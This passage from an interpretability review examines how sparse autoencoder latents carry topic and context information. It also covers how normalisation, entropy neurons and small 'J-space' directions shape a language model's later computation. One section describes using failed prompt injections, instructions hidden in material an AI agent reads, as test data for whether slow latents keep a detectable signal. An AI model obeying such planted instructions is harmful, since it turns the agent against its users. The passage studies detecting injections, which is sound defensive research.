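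| SAE | Variance explained | With only the 20 largest contributions | Latents the decoder uses per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 72.9% | 71.7% | 19.7 |
| Matryoshka | 70.7% | 69.4% | 19.9 |
| Temporal SAE | 70.2% | 68.1% | 19.9 |
| Temporal feature analysis | 62.3% | 29.4% | 3,677.5 |
| Persistent SAE | 72.5% | 68.9% | 559.5 |

The Persistent SAE explains almost as much variance as the standard SAE, but it needs more latents per token. Its 40 largest contributions explain 71.8% of the variance, and its 80 largest explain as much as the full set, so the hundreds of smaller states add almost nothing. In Pythia-160M, all five methods explained between 91% and 93% of the variance.

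### Predicting the current subject

To test whether slow latents follow the topic, Luo and colleagues joined equal-length passages from MMLU questions on different subjects and trained a classifier to identify the subject at each token. They varied the share of latents the classifier could use. The table shows the AUC (0.5 is chance) for Gemma 2 2B. "Averaged" means they applied the update rule to the BatchTopK SAE's activations without retraining the encoder.

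| Latents | Order | 1% of latents | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Random | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with a rate of 0.9 | Random | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with learned rates | Slowest first | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | Random | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | Slowest first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's latents, about 164 of them, did almost as well as all 16,384 and nearly as well as latents chosen using the subject labels. So the decay rate is useful for finding topic latents without labels. But comparing the slowest latents with random ones from a standard SAE favors the new method. A fairer baseline would rank the standard SAE's latents by their measured persistence, which also needs no labels.

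With all latents available, the advantage over the standard SAE shrinks to 0.83 against 0.79. Simply averaging the standard SAE's activations with a fixed rate of 0.9 does better than either, at 0.91, although it ruins the reconstruction. The likely reason is that the topic stays the same from word to word while most other content changes. If the other content were independent at each token, averaging with rate $\lambda$ would multiply its variance by

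$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

which is 1/19 at a rate of 0.9. At 0.99 the averaging is much stronger, but the AUC was lower, at 0.87, probably because the state still contains the previous subject long after the text has moved on.

Much of the clear topic signal in the slow states therefore comes from the SAE's own averaging. Luo and colleagues compared the slow latents' activations at every pair of tokens in one text made of four sentences on four subjects. The activations were barely more similar within a subject (0.17) than across subjects (0.14). For the states, the difference was 0.57. Some of that gap would appear wherever one drew the boundaries between subjects, because averaging makes neighbouring tokens alike. The classifier is better evidence because it was tested on recognising subjects in documents that weren't in its training data.

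The 0.79 for the plain SAE is perhaps the most informative number about the model itself, because it comes from individual tokens without averaging. It suggests that many tokens in the middle of Gemma 2 2B already contain a fair amount of information about the subject.

Topic information seems to be spread over groups of latents. Luo and colleagues found sets of latents that tend to be active near one another, including one for sports, one for clinical studies and one for family. The latents usually active near a given latent were more active when a new document continued the previous document's subject than when the subject changed, and this difference was larger for them than for the given latent.

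### Detecting a prompt injection later in the text

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. Luo and colleagues used prompt injections to test whether slow latents keep information other than topics. They collected transcripts of agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, some with an injection and some without. They kept only injections that had failed, so that no harmful action by the agent would reveal which transcripts contained one. They then ran Gemma 2 2B on the transcripts. They trained a classifier to detect the injection at the last token of the untrusted passage and applied it, without retraining, up to 350 tokens later.

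The fast latents and the standard SAEs gave the strongest signal at the passage. At later tokens, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow latents kept a clearer signal.

If the slow latents have rates like the published ones, their stored state can't explain this. At a rate of 0.918 per token, less than a trillionth of the state remains after 350 tokens. Keeping even a tenth would take a rate of about 0.993. The latents must therefore have been activated again along the way, which Luo and colleagues also consider part of the explanation. The signal may still have been in Gemma's own residual stream, or the later text may have revealed it, for instance if the agent remarked on the strange instruction.

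They then asked Gemma whether the transcript contained an injection and pushed the residual vector at the end of the question by 10% of its length. Pushes along a direction built from the slow latents shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" further and more consistently than pushes along directions from the other SAEs or the fast latents. This shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that Gemma relies on the signal at its natural size or that the original agent had any such signal.

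### Context held at punctuation

The fast latents of the Persistent SAEs are relatively more active at nouns, and the slow ones at punctuation and conjunctions, even though nouns carry far more information about a topic than commas do. One explanation is that models store a summary of the preceding text at punctuation tokens.

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the preceding text they could recover from a single token. They combined the token's vectors from all layers into one and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the text from it. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst.

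They also tested Llama 3 8B with such words removed from the input. Removing punctuation lowered accuracy on MMLU from 43.0% to 41.9%, and removing common function words lowered it to 36.5%. On a test with facts scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of text, the same removals lowered accuracy from 38.8% to 35.9% and 33.1%, respectively. Accuracy also fell on both tests when GPT-4o removed only what it judged unnecessary. This is weak evidence that the removed words store context, because text without "the" and "of" is unlike the model's training data and would be harder to understand even if those words stored none.

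In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, then zeroed the residual vectors at certain tokens in one layer at a time. In GPT-2, full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for the right answer in five of 12 layers. This was true in only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's.

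Even the GPT-2 result is less striking than it sounds, because in the later layers it depends mainly on the question mark, the last token of the prompt, where the model has to assemble its answer anyway. A better test of whether a full stop summarises its sentence is to replace the vector at the first full stop with one from another prompt. When Chauhan and colleagues did this at layer 4 of DeepSeek, the model gave the answer that fitted the other prompt about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at most other layers. In Gemma the replacement had almost no effect. Whether punctuation holds a summary seems to depend on the model, and much of the evidence on slow latents comes from Gemma 2 2B, which belongs to the family with the least sign of it.

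The SAE's limit on active latents could also produce the pattern. A noun such as "telescope" needs several latents for the word itself, which may displace a weaker astronomy latent. A comma needs few latents, so the astronomy latent can stay active. The topic signal would then be equally strong at both tokens, and only its chance of crossing the threshold would differ. Comparing projections instead of activations would settle this. The same reasoning applies to the reconstruction test, since a noun's vector must represent both the noun and the context.

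Attention sinks at punctuation are a different matter, because the large values there are nearly constant and contain nothing about the preceding sentence.

### Averaging over a whole turn

If averaging brings out the topic, one could average over a speaker's whole turn. Anthropic describes preliminary work on such turn-averaged SAEs in a research note from June 2026. The researchers averaged the residual vectors over each user or assistant turn and trained an SAE on these means. They used the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a large set of real conversations.

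In one example, the user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answers 95. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE concern digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerns wrong answers to number puzzles, a property of the whole exchange that no single word expresses.

Given the latents for one turn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the turn from among ten 74% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95% of the time with the ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE's latents often correspond to particular words in the turn. But Claude preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of the turn 77% of the time. The method also worked on turns 150 times longer than the training average.

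Averaging a projection over a turn doesn't show how long the signal lasts. A projection of 100 on one token and 0 on the next 99 has the same mean as a projection of 1 on all 100. For the same reason, the average is sensitive to massive activations, which account for nearly all the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B even when the first position is excluded. If a turn contains one token with a massive activation, the average could reveal little about the other tokens.

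### Are slow latents also dense or large?

Luo and colleagues rank latents by decay rate but don't report how often the slow ones are active or how much of the residual vector they account for. Their published examples of slow latents each concern a single subject, such as cosmology, ethnic conflict or muscle cars, so these latents can't be dense in a corpus as broad as the Pile. But Luo and colleagues chose examples that a language model could explain well, and slow latents were generally harder to explain than fast ones, so some of the other slow latents may be dense.

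The number of active latents roughly indicates each method's overall density. A Persistent SAE for Gemma 2 2B uses 559.5 of its 16,384 states per token, so the average state is active on 3.4% of tokens. Most of these active states are small remainders of earlier activations. In temporal feature analysis, the average latent is active on 22% of tokens, which would count as dense by the usual threshold of 10%. This is largely because training doesn't limit how many latents the predictable part can use. Lubana and colleagues note that a small number of directions could produce the patterns in the predictable part, so the same slow information might look much sparser in other coordinates.

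The closest evidence on the magnitude of topic information is the size of the predictable part. It made up 74% to 81% of the norm of the reconstruction across stories, web text and code, but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, compared with 64% to 66% for the new information. A component that is the same at every token adds to the norm but not to the variance, so much of the predictable part is probably a constant unrelated to the topic. The part that varies is modest in size, and it carries information about the event, the speaker and the position as well as the topic. Lubana and colleagues didn't break the predictable part down by direction.

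The run lengths that Sun and colleagues measured in Gemma 2 2B show that at least a few dense latents are persistent, but not whether the most persistent latents tend to be dense. Researchers could test this with little work by using existing SAEs to compute the density and share of squared length for each latent whose persistence is already known.

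## Does a larger direction have more influence on later computation?

A larger direction has more influence only if later weights respond to it, so size alone is a poor guide. The last layers of several models contain large directions that barely affect which word the model ranks first. The middle layers of Claude models contain small directions that the models need for multi-step reasoning. However, when one component of the residual vector grows, normalisation always shrinks all the others.

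### What normalisation does to a large component

Suppose a residual vector has two coordinates and all the learned gains are 1. RMSNorm divides $(100, 3)$ by $\sqrt{(100^2+3^2)/2}$, or about 70.7, and it divides $(0, 3)$ by $\sqrt{3^2/2}$, or about 2.1. The second coordinate is 3 in both vectors before normalization, but becomes 0.04 in the first and 1.41 in the second.

| Vector | First coordinate afterwards | Second coordinate afterwards |
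|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0 | 1.41 |
| (3, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| (10, 3) | 1.35 | 0.41 |
| (100, 3) | 1.41 | 0.04 |

Raising the first coordinate from 10 to 100 increases its normalised value by only 4% but cuts the other coordinate's by 90%. Once a direction dominates the vector, enlarging it further mainly shrinks the normalised values of the other directions.

A model's weights can compensate for a component that is equally large on every token by scaling the other components back up, but because the weights are fixed, they can't do this if the component's size varies from token to token.

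The size of a direction and its connections to later weights combine in a simple way. Suppose a unit in the next block multiplies the normalised vector by weights $w$. With gains of 1, a direction $u_j$ with projection $p_j$ contributes

$$\sqrt{d}\;\frac{p_j}{\lVert x \rVert}\,(w \cdot u_j).$$

The first part is the direction's normalised size, which depends on $S_j$, its share of the squared length. The dot product $w \cdot u_j$ measures how strongly the direction connects to that unit. If the direction is perpendicular to everything else in the vector, removing it multiplies all the other contributions by $1/\sqrt{1-S_j}$ after normalisation.

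For example, direction A might have a share of 36% and a connection of 0.01, and direction B a share of 1% and a connection of 0.5. Leaving out the common factor $\sqrt{d}$, A contributes $0.6 \times 0.01 = 0.006$ and B contributes $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, over eight times as much. But removing A makes everything else 25% larger, while removing B makes it only 0.5% larger.

### Directions that the output matrix nearly ignores

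Real models have directions like A in the last layer. The output matrix of GPT-2 small turns a residual vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, one for each vocabulary entry. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along each of 768 perpendicular directions. The values fall sharply to nearly zero at about the 755th, so the matrix shrinks vectors along the last dozen or so directions almost to zero.

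Some neurons in the last feed-forward block, called entropy neurons, write almost exclusively along these directions, and with unusually large weights. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful.

A component along an ignored direction adds nothing to any score, but it lengthens the vector, so the final normalisation shrinks the other components. If the new component makes up 75% of the squared length, all the scores halve. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give three words probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Halving the scores changes these to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The ranking stays the same, but the entropy nearly doubles, from 0.44 to 0.83 nats.

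To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, first with normalisation working as usual and then with its divisor frozen at the original value. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Similar neurons exist in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In repeated text, for example, entropy neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss when it doesn't.

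Sun and colleagues looked for SAE latents with the same function in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They took the ten directions that least affect the output matrix's result and measured how much of each latent's encoder vector lies in them. They call a latent null-space-aligned if that amount exceeds 0.2. Only 0.4% of latents qualify, but three-quarters of those are dense.

The printed formula for this measure is wrong, or at least doesn't match its description. With $v_1, \dots, v_{10}$ for the ignored directions and $e_i$ for the encoder vector, it reads

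$$\alpha_{10} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j \cdot e_i}{\lVert e_i \rVert}.$$

The text calls this the fraction of the encoder's norm that lies in the subspace, but it is a signed sum, in which positive and negative components cancel. The fraction of the norm would be

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{10} (v_j \cdot e_i)^2}}{\lVert e_i \rVert},$$

which is the kind of ratio that Stolfo and colleagues used for neurons. If an encoder vector of length one has components of 0.6 and −0.6 along two of the directions and none along the others, the printed formula gives 0, while the true fraction is 0.85. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, so the signed sum depends on which sign the software happens to return.

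This is probably a misprint rather than an error in the analysis. Sun and colleagues say they kept one latent from each antipodal pair above a cutoff, to avoid redundancy. With the printed formula, two latents with opposite encoders would get values of opposite sign, so they could not both be above a positive cutoff.

Even with the right formula, the threshold is lenient. A latent that just meets it, with a fraction of 0.2, has only 4% of its squared length in the ignored directions. A random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a fraction of about 0.07.

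Sun and colleagues tested each latent with a score above 0.3 by setting the value along its decoder direction to that of the SAE's bias, which removes the information there. Removing some of these latents changed the entropy of the prediction far more than removing 50 random latents did. Latent 14325 had the largest effect, and its combined activation with its opposite, 13748, closely follows the entropy. Removing this direction lowered the entropy, as expected if it normally lengthens the vector and shrinks the logits. The change was substantially smaller when they froze the divisor in RMSNorm, so much of the effect comes from normalisation.

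A direction must be large to work this way, since removing a share of 1% changes the scale by only 0.5%. Latent 14325 therefore seems to be dense, large and influential, but it carries the model's confidence in the next word rather than the subject of the text. Other null-space latents barely changed the entropy, and Sun and colleagues speculate that some of them track attention sinks instead.

### Small directions with large effects

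The opposite case comes from a study of directions that represent words a model could say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found these directions in Claude models with a method they call the Jacobian lens:

1. For a token $t$ at layer $\ell$, compute how a tiny change to the residual vector would change the final vectors at that token and every later token $t'$. The matrix of these rates of change is the Jacobian.
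2. Average this matrix over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

3. Multiply the output matrix by $J_\ell$. Each row of the result is a direction at layer $\ell$ for one vocabulary entry.

Multiplying a vector by the output matrix alone, as in the alphabet test, ignores what later layers do. The Jacobian includes their average effect. Averaging over prompts picks out directions that make a word more likely in general, rather than in a single context.

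Gurnee and colleagues define "J-space" as the set of vectors that are sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The J-space part of the residual stream never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. They tested what this part does, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The correct answer to one prompt is the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the middle layers. Exchanging the vector's components along "spider" and "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such exchanges produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

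They also split independently obtained concept representations into a J-space part and the rest, then exchanged each part separately. In the first task in the table, the model picks an item from a category such as sports and names it. The exchange succeeds if the new item is among the five most likely outputs. The second task uses questions like the one about the spider, and the new answer must be the most likely output.

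| What they exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens directions for the words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance in the first task and 10–15% in the second. It is naturally about a quarter as long as the rest, but in the naming task Gurnee and colleagues scaled both parts to the same length, so the 59% and 5% compare their effects at equal length.

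A separate experiment removed the ten strongest of these directions at each token, without amplifying any. In the most extensive version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on MMLU and sentiment classification hardly changed. Small directions can therefore be essential for some tasks even at their natural size.

Some of these results follow from the method, which selects directions by their average effect on the output, so they are bound to affect what the model says. Their effect on intermediate steps that the model doesn't state is less predictable and therefore more interesting. Gurnee and colleagues also report that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers amplify these directions about ten times as much as random ones. But the Jacobian already includes the effect of those blocks, so the method favours directions that they amplify.

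Among directions of the same kind, larger ones do have more influence. In 192 exchanges between countries, months, animals or numbers, the model gave the new answer 76 times, and this rose to 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the exchange. Exchanges at normal strength also worked better when the original concept had a higher cosine similarity with the residual vector.

A direction's influence also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages without naming the language, and the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. With a Spanish passage, swapping the Spanish direction for the French one made the model identify the passage as French and name Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. After the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

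The J-space seems to carry topics too. Removing its strongest directions disrupted predictions that depended on the subject of a clinical paper or the historical setting of a speech. In lists that changed category every 20 words, such as from animals to colours, words for the current category ranked high throughout its block and fell from the top ranks within a few words of the change. These signals are persistent and influential but small. Each direction stands for one word, so it needn't be dense.

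*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses from outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a space of this kind, but not of every detail of its structure, and the figures for variance and amplification are among those details. He thinks some of this evidence may have other explanations or may not generalise to other models. He also calls the lens an imperfect approximation, partly because it only has directions for single vocabulary entries and so can miss concepts that take several tokens to write. The true space may therefore account for more than 10% of the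 variance.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness behind the title's "global workspace". They mainly object that the study doesn't fully show the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information that the theory predicts. They also suspect that a count of 25 active directions overstates the capacity, because many are facets of one idea. Gurnee and colleagues later added analyses that partly address both points. Neither objection affects the finding that small directions can have large effects.

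### Connections to later layers

If connections matter more than size, they should help predict which of two similar latents has an effect. Liu and Deng (2026) tested this in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, using SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They multiplied each decoder vector by the output matrix and flagged the latent if the tokens it promoted most were closely related and its effect was concentrated on a few of them.

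They then removed each flagged latent on the text that activated it most and recorded the change in the score of its top token. For comparison, they removed an unflagged latent of matched norm that was active at the same position. Removing the flagged latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. Across the layers they tested, it changed the score by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the unflagged one.

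Liu and Deng used the query and key weights of the next layer's attention heads to predict which latents would make a token attend to only a few others or receive a lot of attention. Removing latents of the first kind changed the predicted head's attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing the matched latents did. For the second kind, the ratio was 9 to 37.

These comparisons don't fully control for size. Liu and Deng removed each flagged latent where it was most active, while the comparison latent only had to be active. In the attention tests, they matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the activations that multiply them. Differences in size might explain a ratio of 9 but are very unlikely to explain a ratio of 2,161. The tests also measure effects only where the weights predict them, so they don't show that flagged latents have more influence on the model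 overall.

In Gemma, the latents' connections to attention were strongest in the middle layers, and latents with no coherent set of top tokens tended to have stronger connections. A dense middle-layer latent could therefore affect where tokens attend even if its top tokens under the output matrix look meaningless.

A research note from Anthropic in May 2026 gives an example in which a feature's effect depends on its connections to later features. Two features of a cross-layer transcoder are active on the same token in a question about the colour of grass. In other texts, both are active on the word "green", and both promote words for green. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second has no effect. The second connects mainly to later features for the hexadecimal codes that represent colours on web pages. When the question asks for the hexadecimal value of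 green, suppressing the second feature changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

To see whether this generalises, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would give 0.5.

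| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| That text and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| That text and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections helped more than promoted words did, but even the best score was much closer to guessing than to perfect. With only ten groups, this is weak evidence. Claude's input also didn't include how strongly each feature was active, so the experiment can't show whether connections predict effects better than size does.

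### Changing the angle or the length

Enlarging a residual vector's component along one direction turns the vector towards that direction and lengthens it. Vardhan and Teja separated these effects in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M (*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, 2026). They either rotated every token's vector towards a random direction or scaled it up or down, moving it the same distance either way. For a vector of length 20 and a distance of 5, that means rotating by about 14° or scaling by 0.75 or 1.25.

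The table gives the rise in the model's next-token loss, which is normally 4.107.

| Distance | Rotation | Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 3.757 | 0.700 |
| 20 | 7.750 | 5.433 |

Rotation did 42.9 times as much damage as scaling at the smallest distance and 1.4 times as much at the largest. This fits with how normalisation works, because scaling a vector doesn't change the normalised input to the next block. Scaling can only do damage through the residual sum, where the same block output changes the direction of a longer stream less.

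The result was reversed for grammar. The model normally prefers sentences like "The dogs run" to ones like "The dogs runs" 89.5% of the time. At a distance of 5, scaling reduced this to 69.1%, while rotation reduced it only to 87.9%. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes how deeply a word is embedded in the sentence's structure, and they show that scaling removes most of the correlation between the two. This evidence seems weak, because the original correlation of 0.142 accounts for only 2% of the variance. Random scaling would also weaken any correlation with length, whether or not the model uses that correlation.

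The loss result doesn't hold for every model. OPT-1.3B behaved like Pythia, but in TinyLlama, scaling did about five times as much damage as rotation at small distances. Vardhan and Teja point to TinyLlama's use of RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. But both kinds of normalisation remove length, so that difference alone probably can't explain the reversal. TinyLlama's residual vectors may instead be shorter, in which case scaling by the same distance could shrink them almost to zero.

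Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested how well classifiers could detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activation vectors in seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only a vector's angle did almost as well as those given the whole vector, while those given only its length were near chance. The length of the whole vector therefore carries little information about these concepts.

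The size of a single direction may still matter. Aparin and Gaintseva measure how much of a concept is present by the cosine between the residual vector and the concept's direction. That cosine is the projection divided by the residual vector's length, so its square is the share $S_j$. Their results support measuring a direction by its share instead of its absolute projection.

Aparin and Gaintseva also steered the models to a fixed cosine and varied only the vector's length. A cosine of 0.7 is very strong steering, since a single direction then makes up 49% of the squared length. Making the vector modestly longer reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and barely changed the effect on the concept. They suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for other information. However, the next block gets the same normalised input at any length. It seems more likely that perplexity falls because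 later blocks, which are responding to an unnatural input, change a longer vector proportionally less.

### Which measurements predict influence?

A direction's share of the residual vector's squared length is a better guide to its influence on later computation than its absolute projection. This share also predicts how much removing the direction would strengthen everything else. Predicting the direction's direct effect also requires knowing how strongly it connects to the weights that receive it. The product of normalised size and connection strength is probably the best simple predictor, but nobody seems to have tested it on dense latents.

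For a direction to carry information about texts, its share should also vary between them, but a massive activation's share hardly varies. Density and persistence show only how often and for how long a direction could have an effect.

Interventions are still necessary because nonlinear attention and feed-forward blocks make predictions from weights approximate, and because influence can depend on the task, as the Spanish example shows. The most informative intervention would replace a direction's value with its value from another text, once with normalisation free to change and once with it frozen, and compare the result with that for other directions of the same share. The existing steering test for the context-binding latents in Gemma 2 2B set each latent to twice its earlier activation, so it doesn't show their influence at their natural size.
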